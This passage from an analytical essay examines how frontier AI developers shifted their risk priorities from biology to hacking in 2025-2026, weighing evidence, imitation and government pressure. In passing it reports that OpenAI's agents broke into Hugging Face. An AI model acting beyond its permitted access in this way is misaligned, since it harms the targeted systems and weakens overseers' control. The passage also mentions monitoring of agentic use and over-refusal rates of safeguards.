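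If the developers were simply herding, they should have changed their priorities quickly after the finding. They didn't, but this is weak evidence against herding because the finwas uncertain and the models were old. A developer protecting its reputation would also have kept its priorities the same.

### The rise of hacking

The evidence on hacking was much clearer, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded within months. According to its system card, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

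| Date | Developer | Step on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Reported an early warning for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Withheld Mythos Preview from general release |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 with filters for hacking and advanced biology |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical |
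| September 2026 | OpenAI | Named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users |

Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. Anthropic first gave it to selected companies and government agencies so they could repair their systems, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. *Overview*, an unofficial guide to the model's system card, notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card without releasing the model generally. Anthropic took these steps although its policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so the policy was a poor guide to how the company would act.

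OpenAI moved quickly once it had its own test results. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. It compared this with its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025 and said it was applying the same principle.

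By September, OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for hacking, a level it had not reached for biology. Hacking had overtaken biology, at least on OpenAI's own scale. This would be surprising if the three developers' shared advisers had permanently fixed biology as the top priority.

Google DeepMind's part in the 2026 shift is less clear. Its early warning dates from 2025. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, it has a program that vets users for access to advanced capabilities, according to a September 2026 Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. But any response by Google to Mythos or to the break-in at Hugging Face is hard to date.

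### Evidence, imitation or pressure

The order of these steps makes simple copying unlikely. OpenAI first rated a model High two months before Anthropic held back Mythos, and Google's warning came even earlier. The three companies took their first steps on hacking over more than half a year, compared with about ten weeks for biology in 2025. One would expect this timing if each company was reacting to its own models.

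OpenAI's decision in August is harder to interpret. The company had its own test results, which Irregular's outside tests later supported. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before. Although Astra was not involved, any company would want to look careful after such an embarrassing incident. OpenAI had reason to take strong measures both because of the evidence and to protect its reputation, so it is unclear from the decision which mattered more.

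Government pressure was also growing. After Anthropic released Fable, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide (SecureBio). The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. After that, any developer releasing a model had a reason to restrict its use for hacking, even if the developer's own tests were reassuring.

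Imitation explains the companies' similar remedies better than it explains their shared concern. Vetting users is one of several ways to limit misuse, and all three companies now do it. They may have learned it from one another, or they may have had little choice because some customers had legitimate uses. The details still differ. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes later Anthropic safeguards that let ordinary users look for software flaws but not write attacks that exploit them, and that block 60% fewer harmless requests than before.

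The developers seem to respond to evidence, but the evidence on hacking was bad news, and a group that always expected the worst would have responded the same way. A better test would be how they respond to strong evidence that a danger is smaller than they had thought. The closest example is OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion as a priority in 2025, but OpenAI justified that with its criteria for severe harm and did not cite a new finding.

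### The claim that biology is next

By September 2026, some of the same specialists expected biology to follow hacking. The Financial Times described a growing belief among AI executives and biosecurity experts that biology might be the next field to need securing. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, expected a "Mythos moment" for biology and thought a serious disruption or a large-scale bioweapon incident was possible within a year (The Irish Times). Dario Amodei had said in June that the industry had benefited from seeing the danger first in cybersecurity, and that the sciences would need vetted access too.

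SecureBio made the most detailed case, using an index that combines models' scores on several of its biology tests. The index has risen steadily, and SecureBio argues that the index's relationship with hacking ability suggests "the same story will unfold in biology". It wants the US government to require independent biological testing for any model the government buys or uses. SecureBio sells such testing and would benefit from this requirement, though it would presumably recommend testing anyway.

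These predictions aren't fully independent, because the Financial Times article, the computer-based study and SecureBio's post partly reflect the views of one small group. Hausenloy co-wrote the study with several SecureBio researchers, including Jasper Götting, whom the article also quotes.

The comparison with hacking also has a weakness, which SecureBio acknowledges. A model can break into a computer by itself, but biological harm still takes physical work by a person. METR notes in its post that models' scores in different fields often seem to rise together. Biology scores could therefore follow hacking scores because models are improving at everything, even if real biological attacks don't follow real cyberattacks at the same pace.

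Biological danger is also harder to recognise. Götting told the Financial Times that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology typically takes slow, expensive laboratory experiments. Steph Guerra of RAND added that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon. Repeating the Boston trial with 2026 models would avoid that problem by using harmless tasks again. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, commits the group to repeating it and suggests including people with more training, such as PhD students. If they did much better with the new models, that would support the prediction without relying on the comparison with hacking.
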